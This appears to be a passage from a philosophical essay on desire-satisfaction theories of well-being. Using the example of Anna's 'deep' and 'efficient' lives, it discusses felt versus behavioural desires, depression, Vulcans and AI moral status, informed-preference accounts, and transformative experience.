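His clearest case for ignoring behavioural strength comes from Fred Feldman. Lois, who feels neither happy nor unhappy, is taking some children round a museum. In front of a dinosaur skeleton, she overhears other visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees that she wouldn't want that. She knows dinosaurs are extinct, so she feels neither fear nor relief.

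On a quieter day at the museum, she overhears nothing and never thinks about the matter. The only difference between the two days is that on the first she has an extra desire, and it is satisfied. If her choices determine how strong a desire is, this is also one of her strongest, because she would pay more to avoid being eaten than to get almost anything else she wants that day. A theory that counts behavioural desires therefore implies that overhearing the visitors benefited her enormously, which is surely false. On Heathwood's theory, it did her no good, because the danger is so remote that she can't feel anything about it. If she came to believe that she was in danger, she would be strongly averse to it, and escaping would benefit her.

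(Heathwood can still say that being eaten would be terrible for Lois. She would intensely want it to stop, and she would lose everything she would have gone on to want and get.)

Other cases have the same structure. You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you say you're full so that your friend will take it. You crave it all evening but never regret your choice. If behavioural desires count, you got what you most wanted and sacrificed nothing. A smoker who spends a month resisting his cravings also gets what he most wants at every moment, yet he has a dreadful month. Heathwood can say that you gave something up and that the smoker's month was bad, because the slice appealed to you and the cigarettes appealed to the smoker, but neither of you had them. Heathwood can also say that Parfit's addict gains nothing from injections that don't appeal to him.

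Counting only felt desires does not exclude moral desires as such. If you would be delighted to see your friend eat the slice and ashamed to have taken it, giving it away may be best for you. Heathwood has also begun to doubt the usual restriction to intrinsic desires, and he suspects that a restriction to felt desires could replace it. A father who longs to see straight A's on his son's report card may want them only for what they will lead to, but seeing them still seems good for him.

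### Anna's scores again

Anna's desires had strengths of 8, 5 and 3 because of what she would choose. Suppose that her goals attract her to the same degree in the deep life, but much less in the efficient one:

| | Strength in her choices, both lives | Attraction, deep life | Attraction, efficient life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boatyard | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| House | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Council seat | 3 | 3 | 1 |

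With the election lost, the deep life scores 8 + 5 − 3 = 10. The efficient life scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 instead of 16, so the ranking reverses. In the tie version, the deep life leads 16 to 4.

Anna makes the same choices as before. In the efficient life she would still give up the council seat for the house, although the two appeal to her equally. She also has no desire about how her life feels, so this reply doesn't depend on the desires about feelings that led to Fanciullo's regress. The reply denies premise 2 of the objection, that her desires are equally strong in both lives. It also fits Railton's requirement, which Heathwood considers the best reason for holding a preference theory. Heathwood points out that Railton wrote of what a person finds attractive and engaging, not of what she is disposed to bring about, and in the efficient life Anna's successes barely engage her.

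The reversal depends on how much attraction she has lost. If each goal attracts her *k* times as much in the efficient life as in the deep one, the efficient life scores 16*k* and the deep life scores 10, so the deep life is ahead only when *k* is less than 0.625. If *k* were 0.7, Anna would still be better off in the efficient life, by 11.2 to 10. In the tie version, the deep life is ahead whenever *k* is less than 1.

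The friend's death complicates this, because the example left out any wish that he should live, and that omission is hard to justify once attraction and aversion are what count. Suppose Anna's aversion to his death has a strength of 7 in the deep life and 1 in the efficient life. The scores become 10 − 7 = 3 and 4 − 1 = 3, so the lives tie. If her aversion in the deep life is any stronger, the efficient life scores higher again. To rank the lives, we now have to compare her joys with her sorrows, much as a hedonist does.

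Heathwood's view that pleasure consists in believing that one is getting what one wants helps explain this. His theory still differs from hedonism if only real successes count, but once Anna knows what she has achieved, her score closely follows how pleased she is about it.

### What the change costs

If only felt desires count, choices no longer measure well-being. Someone who knew every choice Anna would make in both lives couldn't tell that one scored 10 and the other 4, which removes much of what attracted economists to preferences. Heathwood replies that a theory isn't more likely to be true because it makes well-being easier to measure. That seems right, but the theory still works only if there is a fact about how much more the boatyard attracts Anna in one life than in the other. Asking her wouldn't easily settle this, since the efficient Anna might correctly call the boatyard the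 most appealing thing she can imagine only because nothing appeals to her much.

The theory also counts only how strongly something attracts a person, not what the attraction is like. Suppose the deep Anna's enthusiasm for her boatyard mixes awe at the hulls, tenderness towards her grandfather's tools and amusement at the apprentices. In another possible life she feels one steady thrill of the same strength. Both lives get 8 points for the boatyard. Likewise, if the pianist hears far more in the Bach prelude at seventy than he did at thirty, but it appeals to him no more strongly, his score stays the same. The theory therefore captures most of what someone means by a richer life if she means a more intense one, but not if she means one with more variety or a wider range of thought.

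### Few desires, nearly all satisfied

Severe depression is a hard test for any preference theory because it can take away the desires the theory uses to measure how badly someone is doing. Andrew Spaid argues in *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* (2020) that people with clinical depression want almost nothing and get nearly all of what they do want. Under such a theory, they therefore seem to count as relatively well off.

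Suppose that Ben, before his illness, has ten desires of strength 5 and satisfies eight of them, for a score of 40 − 10 = 30. When he is depressed, he wants only to sleep and to be left alone. He satisfies both desires, each of strength 2, and scores 4. Judged by the proportion of desires he satisfies, he has improved from 80 per cent to 100. A summative theorist can say that he has lost 26 points, but must also say that his depressed life is slightly good for him, and better than that of a healthy woman who satisfies five of her ten desires and scores 0.

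In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) discusses Spaid's objection and a similar one by Ian Tully. Tully distinguishes losing interest in things one used to enjoy from getting no pleasure out of satisfying one's desires. He thinks the clearest cases of severe depression involve both, and he takes the two together as a sign that the desires have weakened or gone.

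Mariqueo-Russell answers that many of these desires remain. He denies that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. Someone who forgets to pay a credit card bill still wants to avoid the fine, but for the moment that desire doesn't motivate them. Depression may likewise suppress motivation while leaving desires intact. He cites Steven Swartzer's observation that people with depression often can't do things they care strongly about, which is part of what makes the condition so heartbreaking. If Ben still has his ten old desires and none of them is fulfilled, his score is 4 − 50 = −46, not 4.

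Mariqueo-Russell adds that people often want to see their friends *and* enjoy it, so a depressed person who goes to the party and feels nothing hasn't got what he wanted. Mariqueo-Russell thinks these two explanations together cover most cases. He explains the rest by self-destructive desires to be badly off, which can come from emotional turmoil and low self-esteem, and by the future desires that a depressed person never forms and so never satisfies.

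Counting only felt desires helps with some of these patients. If Ben can't get out of bed but longs to see his daughter, the longing counts at full strength, however little he does about it. If sleep and solitude hold no appeal for him, satisfying his desires for them no longer earns him 4 points.

Counting only felt desires helps less if Ben has become numb. When nothing appeals to him and nothing distresses him, his desires neither influence his will nor have any felt force, so there is nothing left to frustrate and his score is about zero. A theorist can say that he has lost a great deal compared with the life he would otherwise have had, but not that his present state is bad for him in itself. Many people will find that too weak a verdict on severe depression. It may be more acceptable for the efficient Anna, who isn't ill and whose low score also reflects a shortage of good things rather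 than the presence of bad ones.

### Vulcans

Heathwood's theory implies that if a person no longer feels attracted to anything but keeps her goals and abilities, none of her successes benefits her. He considers a being that plays excellent chess and aims to win, but finds nothing appealing about winning and doesn't mind losing. He concludes that neither winning nor anything else is good for this being. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because they picture Spock from *Star Trek*, who has feelings and even cries. He thinks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a better comparison. Such a being might do well or badly as plants and cars do, but Heathwood thinks that this kind of doing well or badly has no moral importance.

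Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, disagrees about a creature much like this one. His "philosophical Vulcans" are conscious. They see, think and act but have no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They may still want to advance science or help those around them, because they judge these things important. As far as Chalmers knows, no actual person is like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel physical pain and feels little or no fear or sadness, nearly fits half of this description, but she has plenty of positive feelings.

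Chalmers asks whether Vulcans have moral status, meaning whether they matter for their own sake when we decide what to do. He thinks their lives matter about as much as ours, so it would be monstrous to kill one to avoid an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five to save one ordinary human. This question differs slightly from whether anything can be good or bad *for* a Vulcan, but he finds it plausible that beings have moral status because things can be good or bad for them.

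Chalmers also considers people who feel very little. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is hard to see how removing the last trace of feeling could make a huge moral difference. If they matter less, then so do actual people with a narrow emotional range, a conclusion he calls monstrous. This argument concerns how much someone matters and leaves open how well her life is going. Chalmers wouldn't choose to become a Vulcan, because Vulcans' experience is greatly impoverished compared with ours. He could therefore agree that the efficient Anna is worse off than the deep Anna while insisting that we owe both the same consideration.

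### Can a Vulcan want anything?

In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies argues that nothing is good or bad for a Vulcan. He thinks Chalmers's examples don't show otherwise, because it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for one's own convenience, and a rainforest has no well-being. On his view, the rainforest matters because of what it means to others. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan still seems about as bad as killing a human, even if we stipulate that its death affects nobody else.

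Smithies's main argument has two premises:

1. Things can be good or bad for a being only if it has desires, or other attitudes in favour of things, that give it reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give a being reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it favours.

Smithies argues that nothing is good or bad for Vulcans because they can't feel pleasure. His first premise is a version of Railton's requirement. He supports the second with Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on radios but has no reason to. Smithies thinks the man has no reason because he takes no pleasure in the thought of turning them on.

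Chalmers objects that Vulcans are not much like the radio man, because they pursue science believing that it is important. Smithies answers that beliefs about value can't be the source of anyone's reasons. If such a belief is unjustified, it justifies nothing, and if it is justified, it only passes on justification that came from something else. Chalmers points out that the same reasoning would cause trouble for beliefs about mathematics. Some beliefs may be justified without resting on anything further, and beliefs about value seem to be at least as good candidates for this as mathematical ones.

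On Chalmers's reply, the Vulcan has a reason to advance science, but this doesn't show that advancing science is good for the Vulcan. Gosling had an excellent reason to visit his acquaintance, and he went because he thought it was right, but he still seems to have given up a pleasant afternoon. If acting on a judgement of importance didn't benefit Gosling, we need to explain why it benefits a Vulcan, who never acts on anything else.

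Smithies challenges the view that consciousness is enough for well-being by imagining a creature called the Blob. It has sensations and simple thoughts such as "That is red", but is indifferent to all of it, including its own survival. Smithies sees no way to make the Blob's life better or worse for it. Chalmers discusses a simpler blob that has only an occasional experience of brightness. He is unsure about that case, but is inclined to include any creature that can consciously think.

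### What consciousness adds to having goals

Luke Roelofs looks for a position between these two. According to Shepherd's account of the argument in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, a being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests, its interests must be able to motivate it, and the right sort of motivation requires consciousness. Beings with conscious states that move them to act therefore matter, whether or not those states involve feeling. This includes Vulcans if their conscious judgements can motivate them, though Smithies reports that Roelofs officially leaves open which kinds of consciousness can motivate.

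Shepherd questions the claim that the motivation has to be conscious. Philosophers call a being that functions just like a human but has no experience a zombie. A zombie that told us about its feelings would mislead us, but a zombie version of a Vulcan needn't claim to have any. It could ask us to respect its plans and values, exactly as a Vulcan would. Shepherd finds no good reason to listen to the Vulcan and not its zombie version.

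Chalmers would save one conscious human over five zombies, and suggests that things can be meaningful, and so valuable, only to a conscious being. Shepherd finds both of the opposing judgements about Vulcans somewhat compelling, and concludes only that if people count Vulcans because of their goals, they are under pressure to count zombies too. Shepherd adds that zombies could have moral status even if nothing is good or bad for them.

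This problem is more direct for a preference theorist. If satisfying behavioural desires makes a life go well, and zombies have such desires, then zombies' lives can go well. Such a theory misses the difference between Anna's two lives, and its scores for them would stay the same if she had no experience in either.

### Emotion without experience

Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford accept that beings without consciousness could have well-being by having their desires satisfied. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, thinks they accept this too quickly. Corporations arguably have goals and beliefs of their own, but hardly anyone thinks they matter for their own sake. "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung," he writes. He suggests that the argument confuses the two senses of "desire". Behavioural desires may not require consciousness, but satisfying them isn't what benefits anyone.

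Mogensen agrees with Heathwood that only felt desires count. He proposes that these desires involve a positive emotion or other positive affect directed at what the person wants, or at least a disposition to have such affect. The philosopher Eden Lin concluded that such desires require consciousness. Mogensen disagrees because he thinks affect may sometimes be unconscious.

One of his examples is a driver so absorbed in controlling a skidding car that she notices how terrified she was only when the car stops and she sees how deeply her fingernails have dug into the steering wheel. He also cites experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, who showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces did not change how people said they felt, but they affected how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. Critics suspect that the faces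 caused conscious feelings too slight or brief to report. The driver's terror may have been conscious too, since it is controversial whether people experience only what they attend to.

Even if these reactions were unconscious, they were so weak that it is hard to tell whether they made anyone better or worse off. Mogensen therefore turns to Kagan's story about a planet of robots that have friends, families and art, but no experience. A scientist catches a robot child to cut it open, and its mother rushes up, begging and protesting angrily. Kagan thinks that killing the child would obviously be wrong because the robots are agents with plans of their own. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but rejects this explanation, since corporations are also agents in Kagan's sense. He thinks we are responding to the robots' emotions. Uriah Kriegel, whom Shepherd quotes, holds that nobody can harm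 a collection of metal plates, and that the emotional language leads readers to assume the robots have experiences. Mogensen gives the case only limited weight, because it is difficult to imagine desperate pleading while keeping in mind that nobody feels desperate.

Mogensen's conditions are much stricter than Kagan's. Goals and planning aren't enough without affect directed at what the being wants. A Vulcan might meet these conditions if its emotions lack only pleasantness and unpleasantness, because Mogensen doubts that these are essential to affect. On his view, a Vulcan with no affect at all doesn't benefit from satisfying its desires, though it might deserve respect for other reasons. He is fairly confident that something like positive emotion is necessary, and gives only modest credence to the view that unconscious emotion would be enough.

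If unconscious attraction is enough, the felt-desire reply answers the original objection less well than it seemed to. A twin of Anna who had all her emotions, in Mogensen's sense, but no experience would also have two lives that score 10 and 4. The theory would respond to the strength of emotions, and what a life is like would affect its score only insofar as those emotions happened to be conscious. A theorist who wants experience itself to count has to side with Lin or require that the attraction be conscious. Mogensen considers that requirement and sees no good reason to add it, but the difference between Anna and her twin might be a reason to.

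### The well-being of AI systems

The same question arises about machines that pursue goals. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have argued that some AI systems may have well-being even if they aren't conscious. Their view is easiest to defend if behavioural desires count. A program that forms plans, and changes them when it learns they won't work, behaves much as if it wanted something, and on the behavioural account there may be nothing more to wanting. If only felt desires count, the program also needs affect, and its success at reaching its goals is no evidence of affect.

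Mogensen sees an obstacle to attributing emotion to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many otherwise different theories hold that emotion involves monitoring one's own body, such as sensing a racing heart, and language models typically have no body to monitor. Fruit flies may be better candidates for emotion. Flies that see a shadow pass overhead several times stay agitated for tens of seconds afterwards, and an anti-anxiety drug makes flies more willing to explore open spaces. But Mogensen also worries that theories based on monitoring the body may describe how emotion works in animals without telling us what it would have to be in a machine.

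Chalmers thinks that AI systems could become conscious before they have any feelings. Engineers have standard methods for building something like perception and thought into a machine, but none for affect. Some propose equating affect with the reward signal a system learns from, or with the reward it expects, but there is little agreement. A system that thought consciously but felt nothing would be an actual Vulcan. If Smithies is right, nothing we did to it could be bad for it, so developers who wanted to avoid causing harm would have a reason to leave feelings out. But if Chalmers is right, treating such systems as tools could be a moral catastrophe.

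## Judging between ways of experiencing one has not lived

Chalmers would refuse to become a Vulcan, but he has never lived without feelings, and a Vulcan who has never had feelings might refuse them just as firmly. Many preference theorists would therefore ask what someone would prefer if she had experienced both lives. Anna doesn't mind how her life feels, even when someone describes the deep life to her in full, but a description may leave out what she would need to know. If she would want depth once she had felt it, a preference theorist can say that the deep life is better for her by her own standards.

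### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill ranks two pleasures by the choices of people who have experienced both and can still appreciate both. If all or almost all of these judges clearly prefer one, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation, that one is more desirable. If they would choose it even though it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other, it is higher in quality. Mill expects the judges to favour the pleasures of the intellect, the feelings and the imagination over those of mere sensation. He observes that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have.

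The deep life could rank high on this test despite its grief, since Mill's judges may accept discontent for the sake of something better. But they rank pleasures, so the grief itself counts only as part of the discontent they accept.

Utility numbers can represent a pleasure that outranks any quantity of another. Suppose a judge gives an evening of Shakespeare a utility of 10 and *n* massages a utility of 9*n*/(*n* + 1). Two massages have a utility of 6 and a thousand have just under 9, so she prefers the evening to any number of massages. She still satisfies the continuity condition, and would choose two massages over an even chance of the Shakespeare or nothing, which has an expected utility of 5. She would violate the condition only if she preferred every chance of the Shakespeare, however small, to any number of massages.

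It is less clear how the judges' preference relates to the value of what they prefer. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, takes Mill to mean that only experienced and competent people can measure the quality of a pleasure. If they measure quality as a thermometer measures heat, without producing it, then they prefer Shakespeare because his work is better, and their agreement is evidence that it is. But then something other than preference makes it better, and accepting this means giving up the preference account.

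The alternative is that an experience is better because people who know both prefer it. But then it is puzzling that other people's preferences should determine what is good for Anna. If almost everyone who knows both opera and football prefers opera, but Anna knows both and prefers football, a preference theorist should surely recommend football for her. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire theories is that we shouldn't judge a person's life by goals completely alien to her own.

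A preference theorist can still use Mill's judges as evidence of what Anna would prefer if she knew both lives, much as we ask friends with similar tastes about a film. Whether the deep life is better for her then depends on that informed preference.

### What Anna would want if she knew

Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Richard Brandt replaced this act of foresight with a procedure. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt calls something good if a person would still desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which he repeatedly and vividly represents to himself every piece of information that would affect his desires. This information is limited to what logic, publicly available evidence and the science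 of his day can provide. Loeb (1995) objects in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that limiting the information to the science of the day makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives.

Railton removes that limit and asks what the informed person would want her actual self to want. This matters because information can remove a person's reasons for wanting things. If Anna knew how every novel ended, she might not care to read any, but she could still want her uninformed self to enjoy them. Griffin requires less than complete knowledge, and counts desires that a person forms by appreciating the nature of what she wants.

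All these accounts try to keep a person's good connected to her own motives while allowing that she can be wrong about what is good for her. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the examples of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and of someone who would love pineapple if he tried it.

In the tie version of Anna's case, if full information gave her even a weak desire for depth, that desire would put the deep life ahead, just as an actual desire would. Parfit's whole-life version suits this reply even better, because it doesn't require a separate strength for each desire. The informed Anna can consider both lives, including the election result and the months of grief, and say which she would rather lead. But she may still be indifferent, just as Rawls's grass-counter may want to keep counting grass,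 and then neither version puts the deep life ahead.

David Enoch asks why better-informed preferences should have more authority if preferences are what make things good. We check a watch's batteries because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, we wouldn't have that reason to check. Likewise, improving someone's preferences seems to make sense only if they track a good that doesn't depend on them. A reader quotes this argument in a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's outline of the debate.

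Someone who refuses pineapple because he imagines that it tastes like turnip has a preference about an imaginary fruit. Information lets him form a preference about the real one. This suggests that a preference theorist can want him informed without supposing that pineapple is good apart from his liking it. This defence of informed preferences requires that he can learn what the real thing is like, which is easier for a fruit than for a whole way of life.

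### Learning about a life by report

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. To be fully informed, a person must learn about the lives open to her either from reports or by living them, and Sobel finds problems with both.

A report of an experience can leave out what it is like to have it. Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. L. A. Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) applies this to the value of experiences. Telling someone that Vegemite tastes like Marmite doesn't help if she has tried neither. Telling her that it is delicious doesn't help much either, because she also needs to know how intense the experience would be. Paul thinks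 it doesn't matter here whether Mary gains a new fact or only a new ability.

If Anna has never grieved, she could read everything written about grief and still not know what she was ranking. Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis Gwern discusses, disagrees. He doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense, so he thinks an ideal judge could rank lives from facts about them. His view is plausible for facts such as whether Anna wins the election, but less so for the depth of an experience, because people often learn how much an experience matters to them only by having it.

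Velleman raises a different problem, one that would remain even if reports could convey everything. A person can represent the same facts vividly in more than one way, and what she ends up wanting may depend on which she uses. A film of the funeral and a diary of the following months might both be accurate but leave Anna with opposite preferences. Brandt would need to say which representation is right, which is hard to do without first deciding what matters in a life.

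### Living both lives

If Anna instead lives the two lives one after the other and remembers everything, the second will differ from the life she was supposed to sample. If she lives the efficient life second, she may miss her old feelings or be glad to be rid of them, which someone who had lived only the efficient life would not. If she lives it first, her first great joy will come after decades of calm and may overwhelm her. Her verdict could therefore depend on the order of the lives, and a preference theory gives no reason to trust one order over the other.

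Sobel also considers letting her forget each life before the next begins and recover her memories at the end. This keeps each life as it would really be, but she eventually has to judge between them. She may prefer the deep life while living it and the efficient life while living that one. When all her memories return, she has two sets of attachments that no ordinary person combines, and she might find one life unbearable only because she remembers the other.

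Gwern lists several replies. One is that some procedure could weigh the ideal judge's conflicting verdicts, though nobody has specified it. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and using a points system to break ties. He thinks a rough ranking is enough because we manage with rough comparisons of ice cream flavours. But even a rough ranking has to be made from some point of view, and Sobel doubts that the judge would have a suitable one. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limits these accounts remove play a fundamental role in how we value things.

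Rosati (1995) asks whether we can evaluate a life we have not lived from outside it. In a review of her paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) explains her worry with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Someone can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream without changing her tastes. But to appreciate the sympathetic life fully, an adviser needs sensibilities that would prevent her from fully appreciating the obtuse one. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change her sensibilities to suit each life, and would have no stable personality from which to prefer either.

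Rosati also thinks such an adviser might have no authority over the person she advises. Someone who lacks empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants for her. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. Similarly, the efficient Anna might reject advice from a version of herself who loves deep feeling.

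Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be, which may conflict with her other desires. An informed adviser could appeal to those ideals. This would help Anna if she admired people capable of deep grief, but not if she had no such ideal. Norlin adds that Rosati hasn't shown that an ideal adviser is impossible, and that her arguments concern only *full* information. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Such a theory wouldn't need a chameleon, but a flat person may be incapable of knowing what depth is like, in which case her preference would stay the same.

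Gwern thinks that Sobel's objections fail if we let the ideal judge make mistakes, since no judge of anything is infallible. People who treat the judge's verdicts as evidence of which life is better can accept this, but it is harder for preference theorists, because if the judge's preference is what makes a life better, she has nothing to be mistaken about.

A commenter called torekp suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for her, which is different from being equally good. If Anna's two lives were equally good, adding a good dinner to the efficient life would make it better than the deep one, but if they are incomparable, it might not. A preference theorist can accept this suggestion and would then no longer call the two lives equally good, but still couldn't say that the deep one is better.

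### Choosing before one knows

Anna can't consult an ideal adviser when she makes her choice. According to Paul, she also can't choose rationally by imagining how the lives would feel. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a first child is both for most people.

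Paul argues from decision theory that a couple can calculate the expected value of having a child only if they know, at least roughly, the value of each outcome. If they are choosing by what parenthood would be like for them, they need to know the value of an experience they have never had. They may guess it correctly, but they have no good reason for their guess. Rules for decisions under ignorance don't help. The maximin rule, for example, selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, so it needs values too. The couple also can't rationally choose to remain childless by what parenthood would be like, because that still requires comparing their present life with parenthood.

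Pettigrew (2018) replies in *Choosing for Changing Selves* by treating a person's future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose that 30 per cent of parents assign parenthood a utility of −12, 60 per cent assign it 3, and 10 per cent assign it 10. Someone with no better evidence could use these percentages as her own probabilities. The expected utility of becoming a parent is then 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8, which she can compare with that of staying childless. She can make this comparison without knowing what parenthood is like, as long as she can estimate how much she is likely to value it.

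Paul objects that a person who chooses this way is alienated from her decision, because she relies on data about other people. Pettigrew answers that she uses the data as evidence about her own values, which is different from letting society make her moral decisions. This seems right, and Anna could do the same by talking to people who began to feel more after years of feeling little.

Sarah Moss also objects that these probabilities don't amount to knowledge and so can't give someone a reason to act. The percentages might be quite different among adoptive parents, or among parents with the same family support as the person deciding. Pettigrew points out that a doctor faces the same difficulty if a treatment has worked in 98 per cent of trial cases but might work less often for patients like hers. If Moss is right, the problem isn't special to transformative experiences.

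### Anna before and after her choice

Anna may learn from statistics how much she will value a life once she leads it, but she also has to decide whether those later values should count. In a 2014 talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire after all her friends and family have become vampires. They tell her it is the best thing ever. They know something she doesn't, but becoming vampires may also have changed what they value.

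In the tie version, Anna starts with no desire about how her life feels, but suppose that each life gives her one. In the deep life, she comes to want depth with a strength of 4. In the efficient life, she comes to want an untroubled mind with a strength of 1. Assuming that we can put all her scores on one scale, she rates the lives as follows:

| When Anna judges | Deep life | Efficient life |
|---|---|---|
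| Before choosing | 16 | 16 |
| After the deep life | 20 | 12 |
| After the efficient life | 15 | 17 |

Whichever life Anna leads, she will later prefer it. If she reasons that she should choose the deep life because she'll be glad she did, she can justify the efficient life in the same way.

Pettigrew thinks this reasoning makes the wrong comparison. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first offers lemon sorbet, with a pill that makes him love the sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second offers the ice cream, with a pill that makes him hate the ice cream and hate the sorbet slightly more. After either pill he would prefer the ice cream, but he should obviously choose the first menu, because he'll love what he gets. For Anna, the relevant later scores are therefore the deep Anna's rating of the deep life, which is 20, and the efficient Anna's rating of the efficient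 life, which is 17.

Pettigrew also counts Anna's present values. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and says she should maximise the expected value of a weighted average of their utilities. If Anna's present and future selves have equal weight, the deep life gets (16 + 20)/2 = 18 and the efficient life gets (16 + 17)/2 = 16.5.

Pettigrew suggests that a person may give more weight to a future self who shares more of her values. Anna doesn't currently care about feeling, so she might give the deep self a weight of 0.2 and the efficient self 0.9, with the rest going to her present self in each case. The deep life then gets 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 20 = 16.8 and the efficient life gets 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 17 = 16.9. The efficient life scores higher because Anna gives much less weight to the deep self, who would value depth most, than to the efficient self.

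The result also depends on the common scale. If we stretched the efficient Anna's scale so that her 17 became 21, the efficient life would win even with equal weights, by 18.5 to 18. We could rule out such stretching by giving the boatyard the same 8 points at every stage, but Anna may not care about it equally in both lives.

Pettigrew admits that his rule can give different results when we describe the same options in more or less detail. In one of his examples, adopting a child scores 2 and not adopting scores 1 if we specify only whether he becomes a parent. If we also specify whether the child is an introvert or an extrovert, adopting scores 0 because his preferences about that change. He answers that the description should include everything that any of his past, present or possible future selves cares about. Anna should therefore include how each life would feel, even though she doesn't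 care about it yet.

Pettigrew's rule is about how to choose, and a preference theorist who also used it to define well-being would have to accept that the weights affect how good a life is. If the theorist instead scores each life by the desires Anna has while living it, as Heathwood does, the deep life scores higher, by 20 to 17. If each later self has the authority to rank both lives, Parfit's problem with the party and *King Lear* returns, and the theorist needs a reason to trust one self over the other.

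Approval after the event can't provide that reason. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this concern about nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter their options. Pettigrew explains in a paper on nudging that people may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values. That change may be for the worse. *Transformative Experiences* (2025), from 1000-Word Philosophy, points out that war makes some people kinder and others more callous. A callous veteran may be quite satisfied with what he has become.

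### Getting used to a flat life

The efficient Anna may prefer an untroubled mind because she can no longer have anything else. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person develops it because of limits on what she can get. Jon Elster's example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Adaptation can also be harmless. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between police work and conservation. Police work would frustrate her now because it leaves little room for self-direction, but people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. If she came to value conformity more, police work might then suit her slightly better than conservation does now. It would be odd to say that she couldn't benefit from a job she had come to like.

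Surveys of life satisfaction wouldn't distinguish Aneri's case from a worrying one. The Happier Lives Institute notes that life satisfaction requires a judgement about how well one's life is going. The efficient Anna has a boatyard, her grandparents' house and a seat on the council, and might sincerely give her life nine out of ten.

Mill would not accept the efficient Anna as a judge. He thought that many people lose their capacity for higher pleasures because they lack the time or opportunity to use it, and turn to lower ones because these are all they can get or still enjoy. This explains why some people who once loved poetry now ignore it. But we should be suspicious if the only evidence that someone has lost the capacity is her disagreement with the other judges. We would need an independent test, such as whether music can still bring the efficient Anna to tears. The deep Anna should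 have to pass a test too, since someone constantly overcome by joy and dread may have lost the ability to enjoy a quiet afternoon.

The loss may also be too gradual for Anna to compare the two lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how a relationship can change a person completely over decades, though no single coffee or dinner does. In the same way, Anna might cut short one period of mourning to go canvassing and find the next funeral slightly easier. Each time, she compares her life with last year's and sees little difference. By the time the difference is large, she no longer remembers the earlier feelings well enough to miss them.

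A preference theorist could discount someone's preference for calm because of how it arose. But a preference for deep feeling has causes too, and someone brought up in an emotional family may have it only because she never knew anything else. Moving away from feeling is also not always a sign of loss. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine spent years wanting to express her emotions in a band, then stopped valuing the emotional side of life and committed herself to particle physics. Nothing in the story suggests that she can no longer feel, and she knows from experience what she is giving up.

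A better test is to restore the efficient Anna's capacity for feeling and see what she wants. If she is horrified at the years she has missed, an informed-preference theorist can say that her contentment was a poor guide to what was good for her. But the restored Anna may just have acquired new values. If she instead feels everything fully for a year, remembers her former calm clearly and chooses to go back to it, the theorist has no reason to dismiss her preference. Anyone who still thinks the flat life is worse for her must hold that depth is good for her whether or not she wants it.

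## Richness as a good in itself, and whether people want it

Hedonism makes well-being depend on how a life feels, so it may appeal to someone who thinks depth is good for Anna whether or not she wants it. But a hedonist who counts only the intensity and duration of pleasure misses much of what people mean by a rich life.

### Haydn and the oyster

*Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2003) returns to Crisp's example of a soul in heaven whom an angel offers a choice between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success, travel and field sports, and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

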